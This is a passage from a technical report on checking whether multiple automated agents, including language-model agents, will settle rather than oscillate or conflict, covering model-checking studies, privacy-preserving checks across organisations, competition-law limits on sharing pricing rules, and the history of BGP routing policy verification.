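Two agents can affect each other only if one changes something the other reads or uses, directly or through other agents. The checker can examine unconnected groups of agents separately, because the whole system settles if every group does. For example, 20 agents with four actions each have 1.1 trillion joint states. If they divide into five unconnected groups of four, each group has 256 joint states, so the checker has only 1,280 to examine.

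If one group affects another but not the reverse, the checker can start with the first group. It then checks the second group once for each state the first can settle into.

This method misses faults that pass through an undeclared connection, and the one between the robot vacuum cleaner and the motion sensor could easily go undeclared. Five apparently separate groups might also draw on the same daily pool of software credits, so the owner should still add up the claims on shared resources across the whole company.

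Dantas and colleagues suggest contracts for agents that cannot be separated completely. A contract could limit each of the five groups to 200 of the 1,000 credits. The owner would check that each group stays within its limit, assuming that the others stay within theirs. If one group exceeds its limit, the results for the other groups no longer hold.

### How far model checkers have got with language-model agents

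A model checker is a program that explores every state a system can reach. Dantas and colleagues found only two studies that verified systems of several language-model agents, and both reduced the system to a single sequence of steps. Other recent work keeps the agents separate but limits the search, for example by capping the number of agents, messages or operations.

In *TraceFix*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model write coordination plans for 48 tasks, such as producing a report or building software. A model checker searched each plan for faults, and the language model used any failing run to repair the plan. In one common fault, a coordinating agent stopped after receiving the expected number of messages. Another agent then retried a failed step and sent one more message, which no agent would read.

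Xia and colleagues normally limited each message queue to three messages. The checker reported any run that exceeded the limit, so it could raise a false alarm about a harmless backlog but would not ignore a longer queue. Five of the 29 repair attempts followed a search that ran out of time. These repairs lowered the queue limit or simplified how the model represented retries. Simplifying retries can remove real behaviour from the model, and a pass then applies only to the simplified plan. The checker also did not look for agents that keep acting without making progress, so a pass is not evidence that the agents will converge. It left this check out because some tasks allow such behaviour, as when a reviewer keeps rejecting a draft.

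Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Systems*, studied agents that read shared data, take time to generate a response and then write a result. If a user changes a trip from 14 June to 21 June while an agent is preparing the booking, the agent may still book the old date. In one system, the model checker found a fault of this kind after exploring about 3,000 to 6,100 states. Showing that another fault was absent required exploring more than nine million states with two agents, and with three agents the search was still unfinished after ten minutes.

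*Token Coherence* (2026) checks a method for keeping shared documents consistent among three agents. Its author expects the method to work for ten but does not claim to have verified this.

*Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking* (2025) checks larger numbers of trained agents, which take turns and are not language models. A search of the whole system handled 23 agents but ran out of memory at 24.

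| Work | Agents | States explored | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues | 3 to 7 | 30 to 7.7 million | All final checks finished in under 60 seconds, half of them in under one |
| Khan, smaller model | 2 | 9,348,770 | Finished in 38 seconds |
| Khan, larger models | 3 | More than 150 million | Unfinished after 10 minutes |
| *Token Coherence* | 3 | About 2,400 | No result for larger groups |
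| *Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking*, whole system | 23 | 100,663,296 | Out of memory at 24 agents |

The number of agents alone does not reliably predict the size of a search. In tests by Xia and colleagues, seven agents that only locked shared files produced at most 2.1 million states. Agents that also exchanged messages produced some smaller state graphs and some much larger ones, because messages can arrive in many orders.

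Khan points out that a fault in a small model also exists in larger ones, since the additional agents can remain idle. Larger models can also have faults that smaller ones lack, as the twenty-one agents sharing a cluster showed. Khan's argument works for a single wrong booking, but not always for endless oscillation. Under a fair schedule, the additional agents must eventually act and might break the cycle, so an oscillation in a small model carries over to a larger one only if the other agents cannot disturb it.

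A checker can also save work by following only the choices the agents make. With this approach, *Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking* handled more than 100 agents in the same environment, though the method reached its 24-hour limit in a Pokémon game. The results apply only to the agents as trained, so retraining one could introduce a fault the check did not cover.

Obtaining those choices from language models is slow. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that queries a model for its decision in each state and passes the resulting graph to a model checker. The language model took up most of the running time. At one second per answer, querying ten agents one after another about all 1,048,576 joint states would take about four months. But an agent whose decision depends on only two others, each with four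 actions, would need to be queried just 16 times.

### Rechecking after a change

Owners can also reuse earlier results. If someone adds one rule to a set of 200 that has already passed a pairwise check, the checker has to compare only the 200 new pairs, not the 19,900 it has already checked. AWS offers an open-source tool for Cedar that can test whether a policy change grants new permissions. Similarly, when an agent changes, owners can recheck only the connected group that contains it.

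The checker must first redraw the connections, because the change may have joined two groups. It should then examine the whole affected group, even if only one number has changed. Suppose the owner of the server pool raises the cost agent's threshold from 0.45 to 0.60 and leaves the speed agent's at 0.70. The cost agent's new rule is consistent on its own, but the pool now needs at least six servers, instead of two, to prevent the agents from undoing each other's work.

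A check that runs only when somebody edits a policy can miss changes elsewhere. *Cedar* gives an example in which an author replaces two policies with one that covers the same list of actions. The two versions are equivalent until someone adds a new action to the application and classifies it under one of the listed actions. The single policy then covers the new action, but the original two would not. Owners should therefore rerun the check when the vocabulary, the shared resources or the underlying language model changes.

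### Choosing a method

For rule conflicts, the number of agents matters less than the language the rules are written in. If the rules use a restricted language such as Cedar, a solver can usually check the whole set.

To check convergence, the owner should first divide the agents into connected groups, because the largest group accounts for most of the computation. If that group has no more than about ten agents, each with a few actions and no memory, the checker can build the whole graph. If the agents have memory, their declarations should include only what affects their decisions. For example, the checker may be able to handle a yes-or-no entry for each agent but not a full record of the last two joint states.

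If the group is still too large, the owner can look for a condition that guarantees the agents will settle, such as a dead band or a quantity that always falls. If there is none, the choice between an abstraction and a bounded search depends on how much harm a missed fault could do. For agents that make payments or control equipment, an abstraction that includes every real move is safer, because its errors are false alarms rather than missed faults. For agents that draft documents, a bounded search may be enough if repeated edits are also limited while the agents run.

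If the search runs out of time, the agents have not passed the check, and when the stakes are high, the owner should make them easier to check. For example, software outside the ten agents could let only one act at a time, which would reduce the graph from 1.07 billion transitions to about 10.5 million. Without that software, the checker would have to include simultaneous moves, as it did for the two file agents.

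## Checking across organisations without revealing everything

The checks described so far assume that the checker can read every declaration. Organisations often have good reasons to keep theirs secret. But Reid and colleagues point out that agents from different organisations can fail together in ways that no single organisation's controls can address.

Suppose a buyer's agent is allowed to pay up to $700 for a part. A checker needs that limit to work out whether the buyer and a seller can ever agree, but if the seller knew the limit, it would ask for $700.

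A bank's agent might hold every payment above $3,000 to a new recipient. A shop whose agent resubmits held payments needs to know how the bank's agent will react. But if criminals learned the rule, they would send $2,900 to avoid the hold.

A security agent might lock an account after five failed logins in ten minutes. A supplier's agent that keeps trying an old password could trigger the lock repeatedly, and a check could find this fault before deployment. But an attacker who knew the limit could try four passwords every ten minutes, or 576 a day, without locking the account.

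The buyer has to hide its ceiling from the party it is dealing with. The bank and the security team could show their rules to a trusted partner, but each additional reader makes a leak more likely.

### What a yes-or-no answer gives away

Suppose the price of the part is a whole number of dollars from 1 to 1,024. The buyer's ceiling is $700, and the seller's floor, the lowest price it will accept, is $600. A perfect checker takes both numbers in secret and reveals only whether the ceiling is at least as high as the floor. The answer is yes, so the seller learns that the ceiling is $600 or more.

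If the seller can ask repeatedly, it can enter false floors. Even starting with no information, it can find the ceiling in ten questions:

| Floor the seller enters | Answer | Ceilings still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 513 | Yes | 513 to 1,024 |
| 769 | No | 513 to 768 |
| 641 | Yes | 641 to 768 |
| 705 | No | 641 to 704 |
| 673 | Yes | 673 to 704 |
| 689 | Yes | 689 to 704 |
| 697 | Yes | 697 to 704 |
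| 701 | No | 697 to 700 |
| 699 | Yes | 699 to 700 |
| 700 | Yes | 700 |

Each answer halves the range, so ten answers narrow 1,024 possibilities to one.

A single honest question can also reveal a lot. If the seller's real floor were $1,000 and the answer were yes, only 25 possible ceilings would remain. A more helpful answer would reveal even more. If the checker proposed the midpoint between the two limits, $650, the seller could double it and subtract its own floor of $600 to get the buyer's ceiling of $700.

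The *UN Handbook on Privacy-Preserving Computation Techniques* (Craddock, Archer and colleagues, 2023) treats input privacy and output privacy as separate goals. Encryption can protect the two numbers during the calculation, but the leaks above come from the answer.

The buyer can limit the number of questions. Three yes-or-no answers can divide 1,024 possibilities into at most eight groups, with 128 in each if the groups are equal. The buyer could also insist that a yes commits the seller to sell at the floor it entered. A seller that enters a false low floor then risks having to sell at that price, but a no still commits it to nothing. The seller could start at 1,024 and work down one dollar at a time, reaching the buyer's ceiling at the 325th question. The commitment therefore needs a limit on questions too, and the seller can get around that limit if it can return under another name,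 which is hard to prevent in an open environment.

### When the organisations are competitors

Competition law also limits what competitors can tell each other. According to the European Union's note to the OECD, *Information Sharing in Competition Policy* (2026), a business must not reveal to a competitor how it has decided to act on the market, or is thinking of acting, if this has the object or effect of distorting competition. A business that declares how its pricing agent reacts to other prices reveals how it has decided to act on the market.

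The European Commission gives a close example in its guidelines on cooperation between competitors, revised in 2023. If a business enters a pricing rule in an algorithmic tool that it shares with rivals, such as the lowest price on a platform plus 5 per cent, the ban on anti-competitive agreements is likely to apply. It can apply even if the businesses never explicitly agreed to align their prices. Announcing the information publicly is not automatically a defence.

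Passing confidential information through an intermediary does not solve the problem either. The UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Pricing algorithms and competition law* (2024) tells businesses not to share such information with competitors indirectly, for example through a consultant or pricing software. Under EU law, the intermediary may also be liable if it knowingly contributes to the competitors' anti-competitive aims. A company that checked rivals' pricing agents for convergence would have to take this risk seriously.

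The OECD's *Information Sharing in Competition Policy* (2026), a background paper for the same meeting, describes a Norwegian case that shows why it matters whether companies know how their rivals will react. Three grocery groups let staff collect and share one another's prices several times a day. The groups argued that anyone could see the prices, but the competition authority found that a chain had less to gain from a price cut when its rivals could match it within hours. It fined the groups 4.9 billion kroner, and an appeals tribunal upheld the decision.

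If a convergence check failed and rivals adjusted their pricing rules until it passed, they would be deciding together how to respond to each other's prices. An authority could easily treat that as coordination.

US courts generally decide case by case whether an exchange of information alone harms competition. The OECD describes a proposed settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to competing landlords. The settlement would stop the software from using rivals' confidential data to set live prices, and would require any such data used to train its models to be at least 12 months old. It still needed court approval when the OECD described it.

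Many checks do not involve these risks. A buyer and its supplier are usually not rivals, and EU rules can exempt an exchange of information between them if it relates directly to carrying out their agreement and is needed to improve how the goods or services are produced or distributed. The European Commission also says that technical standards and safety matters are generally not commercially sensitive. Rivals could therefore probably compare their agents' retry rules, message formats and emergency stops, but they should leave out pricing rules. Even if a regulator encouraged rivals to share pricing rules, EU law would exempt the exchange only if it was legally required.

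### Why a summary may not be enough

Organisations can't always check whether their agents will converge by publishing a short summary of each policy. Jaggard and colleagues studied *n* agents with two actions each, where each party knows only its own agent's reaction function. They proved that, in the worst case, the number of bits the parties must exchange to decide whether the agents converge grows in proportion to 2ⁿ, even if the agents react only to one another's current actions.

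The proof turns convergence into a question about two secret lists. Two companies control one agent each, and the other *n* − 2 agents react in ways that everyone knows. These public agents can move round a long loop of joint states, like the hand of a clock. Each company has a secret list of positions on the loop, and the agents follow these rules:

- A company's agent chooses 0 if the other company's agent is at 1 and the hand is at a position on its own list. Otherwise, it chooses 1.
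- The public agents move the hand round the loop while both companies' agents are at 0. Otherwise, they choose 1.

If all the agents reach 1 and neither list contains that joint state, they stay there. In the proof, that joint state is not on the loop, so it is always a resting state.

If both lists contain the same position, a schedule can let the hand reach that position and then have the two companies' agents act together twice. The agents switch from 0 to 1 and back to 0, and the hand continues round the loop. The schedule can repeat this forever and still be fair. If the lists have no position in common, the two agents can never choose 0 at the same moment, and the system always comes to rest. The companies can therefore decide whether the system converges only by finding out whether their lists overlap.

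Researchers had already proved that this can take about as many bits as there are positions, even if the companies accept a small chance of error. The loop can include a fixed share of the public agents' joint states, so its length grows in proportion to 2ⁿ.

The same example shows why a short summary fails. Suppose two different lists had the same summary. Some position would be on one list but not the other. If the second company's list contained only that position, the agents could oscillate in one case and would always settle in the other, but the summary would be the same in both. Every possible list therefore needs its own summary, so some summaries must have at least one bit for every position on the loop.

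The theorem assumes that policies can be very large. An agent that reacts to 29 others with two actions each may need a table of about 537 million entries. Most written declarations are far shorter. The cost agent's declaration is eight lines long, so only secrecy would stop its owner from sending all of it. An agent that runs on a language model is a harder case because its behaviour may have no short, exact description.

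Short summaries of the policies can be enough for a check if the organisations first agree to use only simple policies, such as a single threshold. Without that agreement, the check will sometimes miss a fault or reject agents that would have settled, though a wrong rejection is safer than a missed fault.

### Publishing the policies or trusting a checker

The simplest way to check for conflicts across organisations is for each one to publish its agents' rules in full. Anyone can then run the check, so nobody has to trust a checker, and the method needs no extra computation. But it suits only rules that are harmless for outsiders to know, such as how long an agent waits before it retries a failed request.

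Alternatively, each organisation can send its full declaration to an outside checker that has signed a non-disclosure agreement. The checker runs the ordinary check and reports the result. The European Commission describes a similar arrangement for market data, in which an independent trustee collects information under non-disclosure agreements and returns only combined figures that nobody can trace to one company.

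According to the law firm Bird & Bird's *The new EU regime for horizontal agreements*, companies can use such trustees in mergers and any kind of cooperation. They can also use "clean teams", small groups who may see the other side's information but must keep it from colleagues who make commercial decisions. The OECD cautions that these safeguards do not automatically remove liability, because authorities look at what information the competitors actually exchanged.

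A trusted checker reads ordinary declarations, so the check takes no more computation than one inside a single company. The organisations have to trust the checker to keep their secrets, run the right check and resist break-ins. It becomes a more attractive target as it collects more fraud and security rules. The next section covers a proposal for a third-party check among internet operators, who were also reluctant to reveal their routing policies.

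The checker's reports can leak information too. A bare "fail" isn't enough to fix the fault, but a failing case can expose a rule. If the checker tells a supplier that a $15,000 invoice would get stuck without human approval, the supplier learns that the customer requires approval for invoices of that size. The checker could instead send the case only to the customer and ask it to fix the fault. It should also limit how often participants resubmit slightly different declarations, since they could use the results to infer each other's rules, as with the seller's false floors.

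### Promising limits without giving the rule

An organisation can promise limits on what its agent will do without revealing how the agent chooses within them. The bank could promise that its agent will accept, reject or hold every payment within a minute, and decide on every held payment within 24 hours. The checker then treats every permitted answer as possible.

Suppose the shop's agent immediately resubmits every rejected payment. The checker finds a run in which the bank's agent keeps rejecting the payment and the shop's agent keeps resubmitting it. The shop can remove the fault by allowing only three attempts. Neither the shop nor the checker has to learn why the bank rejects a payment.

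Promises can also cover numbers, but a looser promise makes the check stricter. Suppose the cost agent and the speed agent, with thresholds of 0.45 and 0.70, belong to different companies. As shown earlier, their pool needs at least two servers. If the cost agent's owner promised only that the agent never removes a server when utilisation is 0.60 or higher, the check would have to require at least six. A promise of 0.50 would lower the minimum to three but reveal more about the real threshold.

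This method needs no special computation, but unless outside software enforces the promises, each organisation has to trust the others to keep them. The promises protect the bank's rule only during the check. Once the bank's agent is running, criminals can probe the rule by sending payments of different sizes and seeing which ones the agent holds. The bank has to watch for this whichever method it uses.

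### Computing on hidden policies

Cryptography can replace the trusted checker with a calculation that the parties carry out together. Andrew Yao introduced the idea, called secure multi-party computation, with a puzzle about two millionaires who want to know which is richer without revealing how much they have. Comparing a buyer's maximum price with a seller's minimum is almost the same problem. *Privacy and Data Protection by Design* (2015) described the technique as practical for certain simple tasks that could be highly valuable.

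*Privacy-Preserving Inconsistency Measurement* (Corea, Kampik and Potyka, 2025) applies it to hidden rule sets. In the paper's example, agent A has a rule that nobody on a ban list can be creditworthy. Agent B has a rule that platinum customers are creditworthy, and its records show that one platinum customer is on the ban list. The aim is to check whether the two agents' rules and records contradict each other.

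There are three facts, each true or false, and so eight combinations. The method then has four steps:

1. Both agents list the combinations in the same order. Each writes 1 beside every combination that fits its own rules and records, and 0 beside the rest. A has six 1s, and B has a single 1, where all three facts are true.
2. A encrypts its eight digits with a key that only A can undo, and sends them to B.
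3. B multiplies each encrypted digit by its own digit for that combination. It subtracts each product from 1 and multiplies the eight results together. The encryption allows this arithmetic, but B cannot read the numbers.
4. A decrypts the final number. It is 0 if at least one combination suits both agents, and 1 if none does.

Here the result is 1, because A's rule excludes the only combination that fits B's records. A learns that there is a contradiction but not where it is. B learns nothing unless A shares the result or they repeat the method with their roles reversed.

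The number of combinations doubles with each added fact, so 20 facts produce about a million and 30 about a billion. Corea and colleagues derive this growth mathematically but do not report running times. They also describe a method for estimating how far two rule sets disagree. The more efficient version reveals how many combinations fit A's rules. Hiding that number requires padding A's list to the full number of combinations.

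The basic test is also narrower than the search for rule conflicts described earlier, because it checks only whether any combination suits both parties. A duty to pay every invoice and a ban on unapproved payments would pass, because both parties can comply when no invoice arrives. To find the conflict, the parties would have to add a specific case, such as an unapproved invoice for $15,000, to the input and repeat the test for other cases.

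Both parties also have to agree on the list of facts, which can itself be revealing. If the bank's list includes whether a customer has recently changed their phone number, the shop can guess that the fraud rule uses this. The bank could add irrelevant facts to hide this, but each one would double the work.

Corea and colleagues assume that the parties follow the steps but try to learn what they can from the messages. The encryption cannot stop a dishonest party from entering false rules. If A can repeat the test, it can enter rules that allow only one combination of facts per test and find out whether B's rules allow it too. With ten facts, 1,024 tests would give A a set of rules equivalent to B's. The seller needed only ten questions because a price ceiling is a single threshold.

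*Curie* (2017), an implemented system, uses similar cryptography for groups of organisations that want to train a predictive model on their combined data. The members first use declared policies to negotiate in pairs which data they will share. They then compute the model without disclosing the data. *Curie* can also add differential privacy, which uses random noise to limit what the model reveals about any one person. The noise works when the result depends on many people's records, but in the price example, noise strong enough to hide the ceiling would often make the answer wrong.

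The parties could in principle check convergence in the same way, but the graphs of joint states are already large without encryption. Calculations on encrypted numbers are much slower, and stopping the search as soon as it finds a cycle could reveal where the cycle is. The theorem about communication still applies, because encrypted messages count towards the total.

### Proving a property of a hidden policy

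A zero-knowledge proof lets an organisation show that its hidden policy has a stated property without revealing anything else about the policy. Suppose a logistics company runs 12 agents, each working in one of three time slots, and keeps their timetable secret. In twenty pairs of agents, both agents edit the same records, so they must work in different slots. A customer knows the pairs and wants proof that the timetable gives the two agents in each pair different slots.

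The company shuffles the names of the three slots at random. It then seals each agent's slot in a digital envelope, which the company cannot alter and the customer cannot open without a key. The customer picks one of the 20 pairs, the company opens those two envelopes, and the customer checks that the slots differ. They repeat this many times, with a new shuffle and new envelopes each time.

If the timetable puts even one of the pairs in the same slot, each round has at least a 1 in 20 chance of exposing it. After 200 rounds, the chance of missing the fault is less than 1 in 25,000. The customer learns nothing else, because each round shows only two different slots with random names. The proof takes only 2,400 envelopes, but proving properties of larger policies can take much more work.

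The customer doesn't have to trust the company's claim about the timetable, but it still needs evidence that the agents follow that timetable, which a later section covers. The company can also control the leak more easily than with the price checker, because it decides which properties to prove. However, proving that a ceiling is above 512, then above 640, would narrow the range just as the seller's questions did.

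Convergence usually depends on several policies, so a proof about one of them is rarely enough. Proofs are most useful when each organisation can prove its own part of a condition that guarantees convergence. For example, one company could prove that its agent never removes servers above 0.50, and the other that its agent never adds them below 0.70. The companies could have promised these same limits, but with proofs each can verify that the other's hidden policy respects them. Corea and colleagues suggest using zero-knowledge proofs before their test, so that each party can show that its own rules are consistent with one another.

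### Agreeing on restrictions instead

Organisations can keep their policies private if they all accept restrictions that prevent the fault whatever those policies are. In the price example, a marketplace could require the buyer to start at $1 and only raise its bid, and the seller to start at $1,024 and only lower its price. Every change would have to be at least $1, and an agent that reached its limit would stop.

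The gap starts at $1,023 and shrinks whenever either agent moves. The bargaining therefore ends after at most 1,023 rounds in which an agent moves, either with a deal or because both agents have stopped moving. Neither has to reveal its limit to a checker, although a buyer that bids $640 shows it is willing to pay at least that much. Participants must trust the marketplace to reject bids that break the rules.

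Restrictions like these also exclude some harmless behaviour. For example, a buyer could not lower its bid after learning that the part was second-hand. The marketplace could let the buyer withdraw and start again, but it would also need to limit the number of restarts, because agents that kept restarting might never finish.

Rivals again have to be careful about what they restrict. The OECD describes the 2016 *Eturas* case, in which the operator of an online travel booking system told travel agencies it would cap discounts at 3 per cent, then changed the software to do so. The EU's Court of Justice held that this could amount to unlawful coordination by agencies that knew of the message and did not publicly distance themselves from it. A common limit on how often agents may retry a failed request is much less likely to cause trouble than one on prices.

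## What happened when internet operators declared and checked their policies

Internet routing is the closest full-scale precedent for checking policies across organisations. In the 1990s, operators began declaring their routing policies in a common language, and researchers worked out what a program could determine by checking them together.

The internet consists of tens of thousands of networks, each run by a company, university or other organisation that sets its own policy. They exchange routes through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). A network that owns a block of addresses announces it to its neighbours, and each network that passes the route on adds its own number to the list of networks along the way. When a network receives several routes to the same destination, it discards any that already pass through it or that its policy rejects. It then picks the route its operator ranks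 highest, comparing route lengths only if there is a tie. The policy also determines which neighbours the network announces the chosen route to, but the operator's preferences stay private.

Gao and Rexford (2001), in *Stable Internet Routing Without Global Coordination*, note that the networks' routes would always settle if each network chose the shortest one. Operators can instead set preferences for longer routes that cost less, but then the routes may never settle.

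### The plan for public registries

*An Analysis of BGP Convergence Properties* (Griffin and Wilfong, 1999) describes a plan in which operators would write their policies in the Routing Policy Specification Language (RPSL), which did not depend on any manufacturer's routers. They would store these declarations in public databases called Internet Routing Registries, and a set of programs would analyse them. One of the programs, RtConfig, would also turn the declarations into router configuration files, so that the routers of operators who used it would behave as declared.

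A simple rule in RPSL looks like this:

```
export: to AS4713 announce AS-HANABI
```

*RPSLyzer* (He, Cunha and Katz-Bassett, 2024) quotes a rule from the entry for network 38639, which says that the network announces to network 4713 the routes belonging to a set of networks named AS-HANABI. RPSL can also state preferences. In another example from the paper, the operator of network 14595 declares a preference for reaching network 6327 through network 13911. RPSL can therefore describe how a network chooses between routes, which most of the formats for AI agents cannot do for an agent's choices.

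If the entries had been complete and current, a program could in principle have checked whether the networks would settle on stable routes. Griffin and Wilfong used small invented examples to show what such a program would have to find.

### Three preferences with no resting state

In an example called BAD GADGET, networks 1, 2 and 3 are all connected to one another and to network 0, which owns the destination. Network 1 prefers to reach network 0 through network 3, network 2 through network 1, and network 3 through network 2, but only if the preferred neighbour is using its own direct route. Otherwise, each network uses its own direct route.

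Each preference is reasonable by itself, since a neighbour may have a cheaper or faster connection. Suppose all three start with their direct routes and then act one at a time:

| Network that acts | Route of network 1 | Route of network 2 | Route of network 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (start) | Direct | Direct | Direct |
| 1 | Through 3 | Direct | Direct |
| 3 | Through 3 | Direct | Through 2 |
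| 1 | Direct | Direct | Through 2 |
| 2 | Direct | Through 1 | Through 2 |
| 3 | Direct | Through 1 | Direct |
| 1 | Through 3 | Through 1 | Direct |
| 2 | Through 3 | Direct | Direct |

The last row is the same as the second, so the cycle starts again. After the first move, only one network at a time has a reason to change, so acting in a different order would not stop the cycle. If all three act at the same time from the start, they all switch to their neighbours, then all switch back.

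The networks have no resting state. In a resting state, each would have to do the opposite of the neighbour it prefers to route through. If network 1 goes direct, network 2 must go through 1, so network 3 must go direct. But network 1 would then switch to the route through 3. Starting with network 1 on its indirect route leads to a similar contradiction. In the terms used earlier, the three networks form a loop with an odd number of negative arrows.

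Checking the policies in pairs would miss this fault. If any one of the three networks leaves, the other two settle, because one of them has lost its preferred neighbour and stays on its direct route. An operator also could not single out one policy as faulty, since changing any of the three would end the oscillation.

### When a link fails or two networks act together

Griffin and Wilfong admit that BAD GADGET may look contrived to an operator. Their next example, SURPRISE, shows how ordinary decisions could produce it. Network 5 hosts a popular website. Networks 1, 2 and 3 reach the site through network 4, which has a fast link to network 5. They could also go through network 0, but they avoid it because its link is poor. As long as everything works, the networks settle on routes quickly.

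Each of the three also has a backup policy. The administrator of network 3 wanted to go through network 2 if the link to network 4 failed, assuming network 2 would still be using network 4. Network 4 was about to change its number after a merger, so the administrator wrote a rule that accepts any network in that position, which means it also matches a route from network 2 through network 0. Network 1's backup policy is outdated because its overworked administrators have not revised it since a link was upgraded.

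If the link between networks 4 and 5 fails, networks 1, 2 and 3 can reach the website only through network 0. Their backup preferences then form the same ring as in BAD GADGET, and the networks never settle on stable routes. The same happens if all three lose their links to network 4 at once, for instance because someone cuts a cable that carries all three links.

SURPRISE would pass a check of the network as it normally runs, so the checker would also have to test every failure that the operators want the network to survive. The number of cases grows quickly. Gao and Rexford estimated that the internet had at least 30,000 links between networks in spring 2001, which makes about 450 million pairs of links that could fail together.

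DISAGREE involves only two networks besides the destination. Networks 1 and 2 each have a direct route but prefer to go through the other. If network 1 acts first, it goes through 2, and network 2 stays on its direct route. If network 2 acts first, the reverse happens. Both outcomes are resting states, so the convergence theorem described earlier applies. Like the two file agents, the networks can keep switching forever if they always act simultaneously.

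Griffin and Wilfong think such precise timing is unlikely to last, because the networks settle as soon as either acts alone. The more practical problem with DISAGREE is that the outcome depends on which network acts first. In another of their examples, PRECARIOUS, a pair of networks like those in DISAGREE feeds a copy of BAD GADGET, which starts to oscillate only if network 1 takes its direct route. If network 1 acts before network 2 at the start, the copy oscillates for ever, although the whole system has a resting state it could have reached.

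### How hard the questions are in general

Griffin and Wilfong then asked how much work a checker would need in the worst case. They proved that several natural questions are NP-complete. Others are NP-hard, so they are at least as hard as every problem in NP, but a "yes" answer may not have a short proof.

| Question about a set of declared policies | Result |
|---|---|
| Is there a resting state in which one given network can reach another? | NP-complete |
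| Is there a resting state in which traffic between two networks takes different routes in each direction? | NP-complete |
| Is there any resting state? | NP-complete for one destination, NP-hard in general |
| Is there no resting state? | NP-hard, even for one destination |
| Is there more than one resting state? | NP-complete for one destination, NP-hard in general |
| Is there exactly one resting state? | NP-hard, even for one destination |
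| Is there a trap, as in PRECARIOUS? | NP-hard |
| Will there still be a resting state after any *k* links fail? | NP-hard for every *k* of at least 1 |

A program can easily check a proposed resting state for one destination by letting every network act once and seeing whether any of them changes its route. The difficulty is the number of proposals. BAD GADGET has 16 ways to connect all the networks to the destination without a loop, and ten networks that are all linked to one another have 100 million.

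Griffin and Wilfong prove that no shortcut works in every case by turning a list of conditions about true-or-false facts into a group of networks. Each fact becomes a pair of networks that behaves like DISAGREE, with one outcome for true and the other for false. A route runs through all the pairs in turn, so the list of networks along it records a choice for every fact. The route must then pass through one network for each condition, and that network accepts the route only if the recorded choices satisfy the condition.

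A copy of BAD GADGET is at the far end, and its networks stop oscillating only if the route reaches them. The whole group therefore has a resting state only if some set of choices satisfies every condition, so a fast method of finding resting states would also solve the standard NP-complete problem described earlier.

These results are about whether a resting state exists. Griffin and Wilfong left open how hard it is to decide whether a network always settles. For agents in general, this is the PSPACE-complete problem described earlier. Griffin and Wilfong's model leaves out many details of BGP, but real policies include every case in the model, so checking real policies is at least as hard.

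They concluded that static checking was probably not practical, because operators did not widely share their policies and, even with complete information, a checker would probably have to rely on rules of thumb. The first reason has held up better than the second, because the proofs concern the worst case and most of the policies operators have since registered are simple.

Griffin and Wilfong preferred a safeguard that works while the network runs. Routers already had one, called route flap damping, which makes them temporarily ignore routes that change too often. But damping only slows an oscillation, and operators cannot tell from it whether conflicting policies or a faulty router caused the problem. Griffin and Wilfong suggested adding information to BGP messages so that routers could detect a policy conflict, identify the networks involved and stop announcing the routes concerned. They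 acknowledged that such a mechanism would be difficult to design.

### Whether policies had caused real oscillation

In 1999, Griffin and Wilfong knew of no case in which conflicting policies had caused real routing instability. Two years later, Gao and Rexford wrote that conflicting policies had not yet made routes oscillate, and suggested that operators' usual business practices might explain why. In *The Stable Paths Problem and Interdomain Routing* (2002), Griffin, Shepherd and Wilfong wrote that it was still unknown whether policy conflicts had caused any of the instability researchers had observed.

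The lack of confirmed cases was only weak evidence that the problem was rare. An oscillation caused by policies looks much like one caused by bad hardware, and to tell them apart, investigators would have needed to see policies that the operators kept private.

Gao and Rexford also mention newer work on a different cause of oscillation. A neighbour connected by several links can attach numbers to its routes to show which link it would like others to use. Routers often compare these numbers only between routes from the same neighbour, which can make their preferences circular. Suppose neighbour X offers routes *r* and *t* and asks for *t*, while neighbour Y offers route *s*. The router prefers *t* to *r* because X asked for it, but its other criteria may lead it to prefer *r* to *s* and *s* to *t*. Researchers had shown that this could make networks oscillate, and no general solution existed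 in 2001.

### Checking inside one network

Static checking worked much better when one organisation controlled everything being checked. A large network may have hundreds of routers, and their configurations can conflict even if no other network is involved. According to *Verifying the Correctness of Wide-Area Internet Routing*, a 2005 report from MIT, operators mainly tested complicated configurations by putting them into operation.

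In *Detecting BGP Configuration Faults with Static Analysis*, Feamster and Balakrishnan (2005) introduce rcc, short for "router configuration checker", which reads all of a network's configuration files before the operator installs them. They explain that faults in these files can send traffic in loops, lose it or send it along unintended paths.

The first difficulty was defining what counts as a fault. Feamster's *Proactive Techniques for Correct and Predictable Internet Routing* (2006) sets out three requirements: routers must learn about the paths that exist, the routes they learn must correspond to real paths, and the protocol must eventually settle. Feamster found that a program could check much of this for a single network using only its configuration files.

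The tool found faults in 17 networks, including those of several nationwide internet providers, and more than seventy operators had downloaded it by the time of the thesis. According to the MIT report, every network analysed had errors, some of them potentially serious and previously unnoticed. So the check was useful even for networks that were already running and seemed to work.

This was easier than checking the public registries because the operator already had all the files and did not have to reveal them to anyone. The files were also the instructions the routers carried out, so they could not be out of date in the way a separate declaration can.

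*Detecting unsafe BGP policies in a flexible world* (2012) proposed extending such checks to groups of internet providers. The providers would share their configurations with each other or with a trusted third party, and a program would check whether their networks would always reach a single stable state. This would detect both BAD GADGET, which oscillates endlessly, and DISAGREE, which has two possible outcomes. The method needs no change to BGP, allows a wider range of policies than earlier approaches and can work with incomplete data.

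This was a proposal for building such tools, and it did not remove the commercial reason for secrecy, because two providers that need each other's links may also compete for the same customers. The private computation described earlier could in principle replace the third party, but the check would then require more computation.

### Local rules that make disclosure unnecessary

A different approach is to restrict the policies so that they cannot conflict. Griffin and colleagues identified the pattern to avoid, which they call a dispute wheel. This is a ring of networks in which each network's policy ranks a route through the next network on the ring above another route it could use. BAD GADGET is a wheel of three networks and DISAGREE is a wheel of two. Griffin and colleagues proved that networks whose policies contain no dispute wheel have exactly one resting state and always reach it.

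Policies that contain a wheel may still have only one resting state, but the guarantee no longer holds. In one example, adding a single permitted route to one network's list leaves the resting state unchanged but allows the networks to oscillate. A checker needs every network's policy to look for wheels, which brings back the problem of disclosure.

Gao and Rexford found conditions that each operator can follow without seeing anyone else's policy. They use the business relationships between networks. A customer pays a provider for access to the rest of the internet, while two peers exchange traffic between their own customers free of charge. There are three conditions:

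- A network prefers any route through a customer to any route through a peer or provider.
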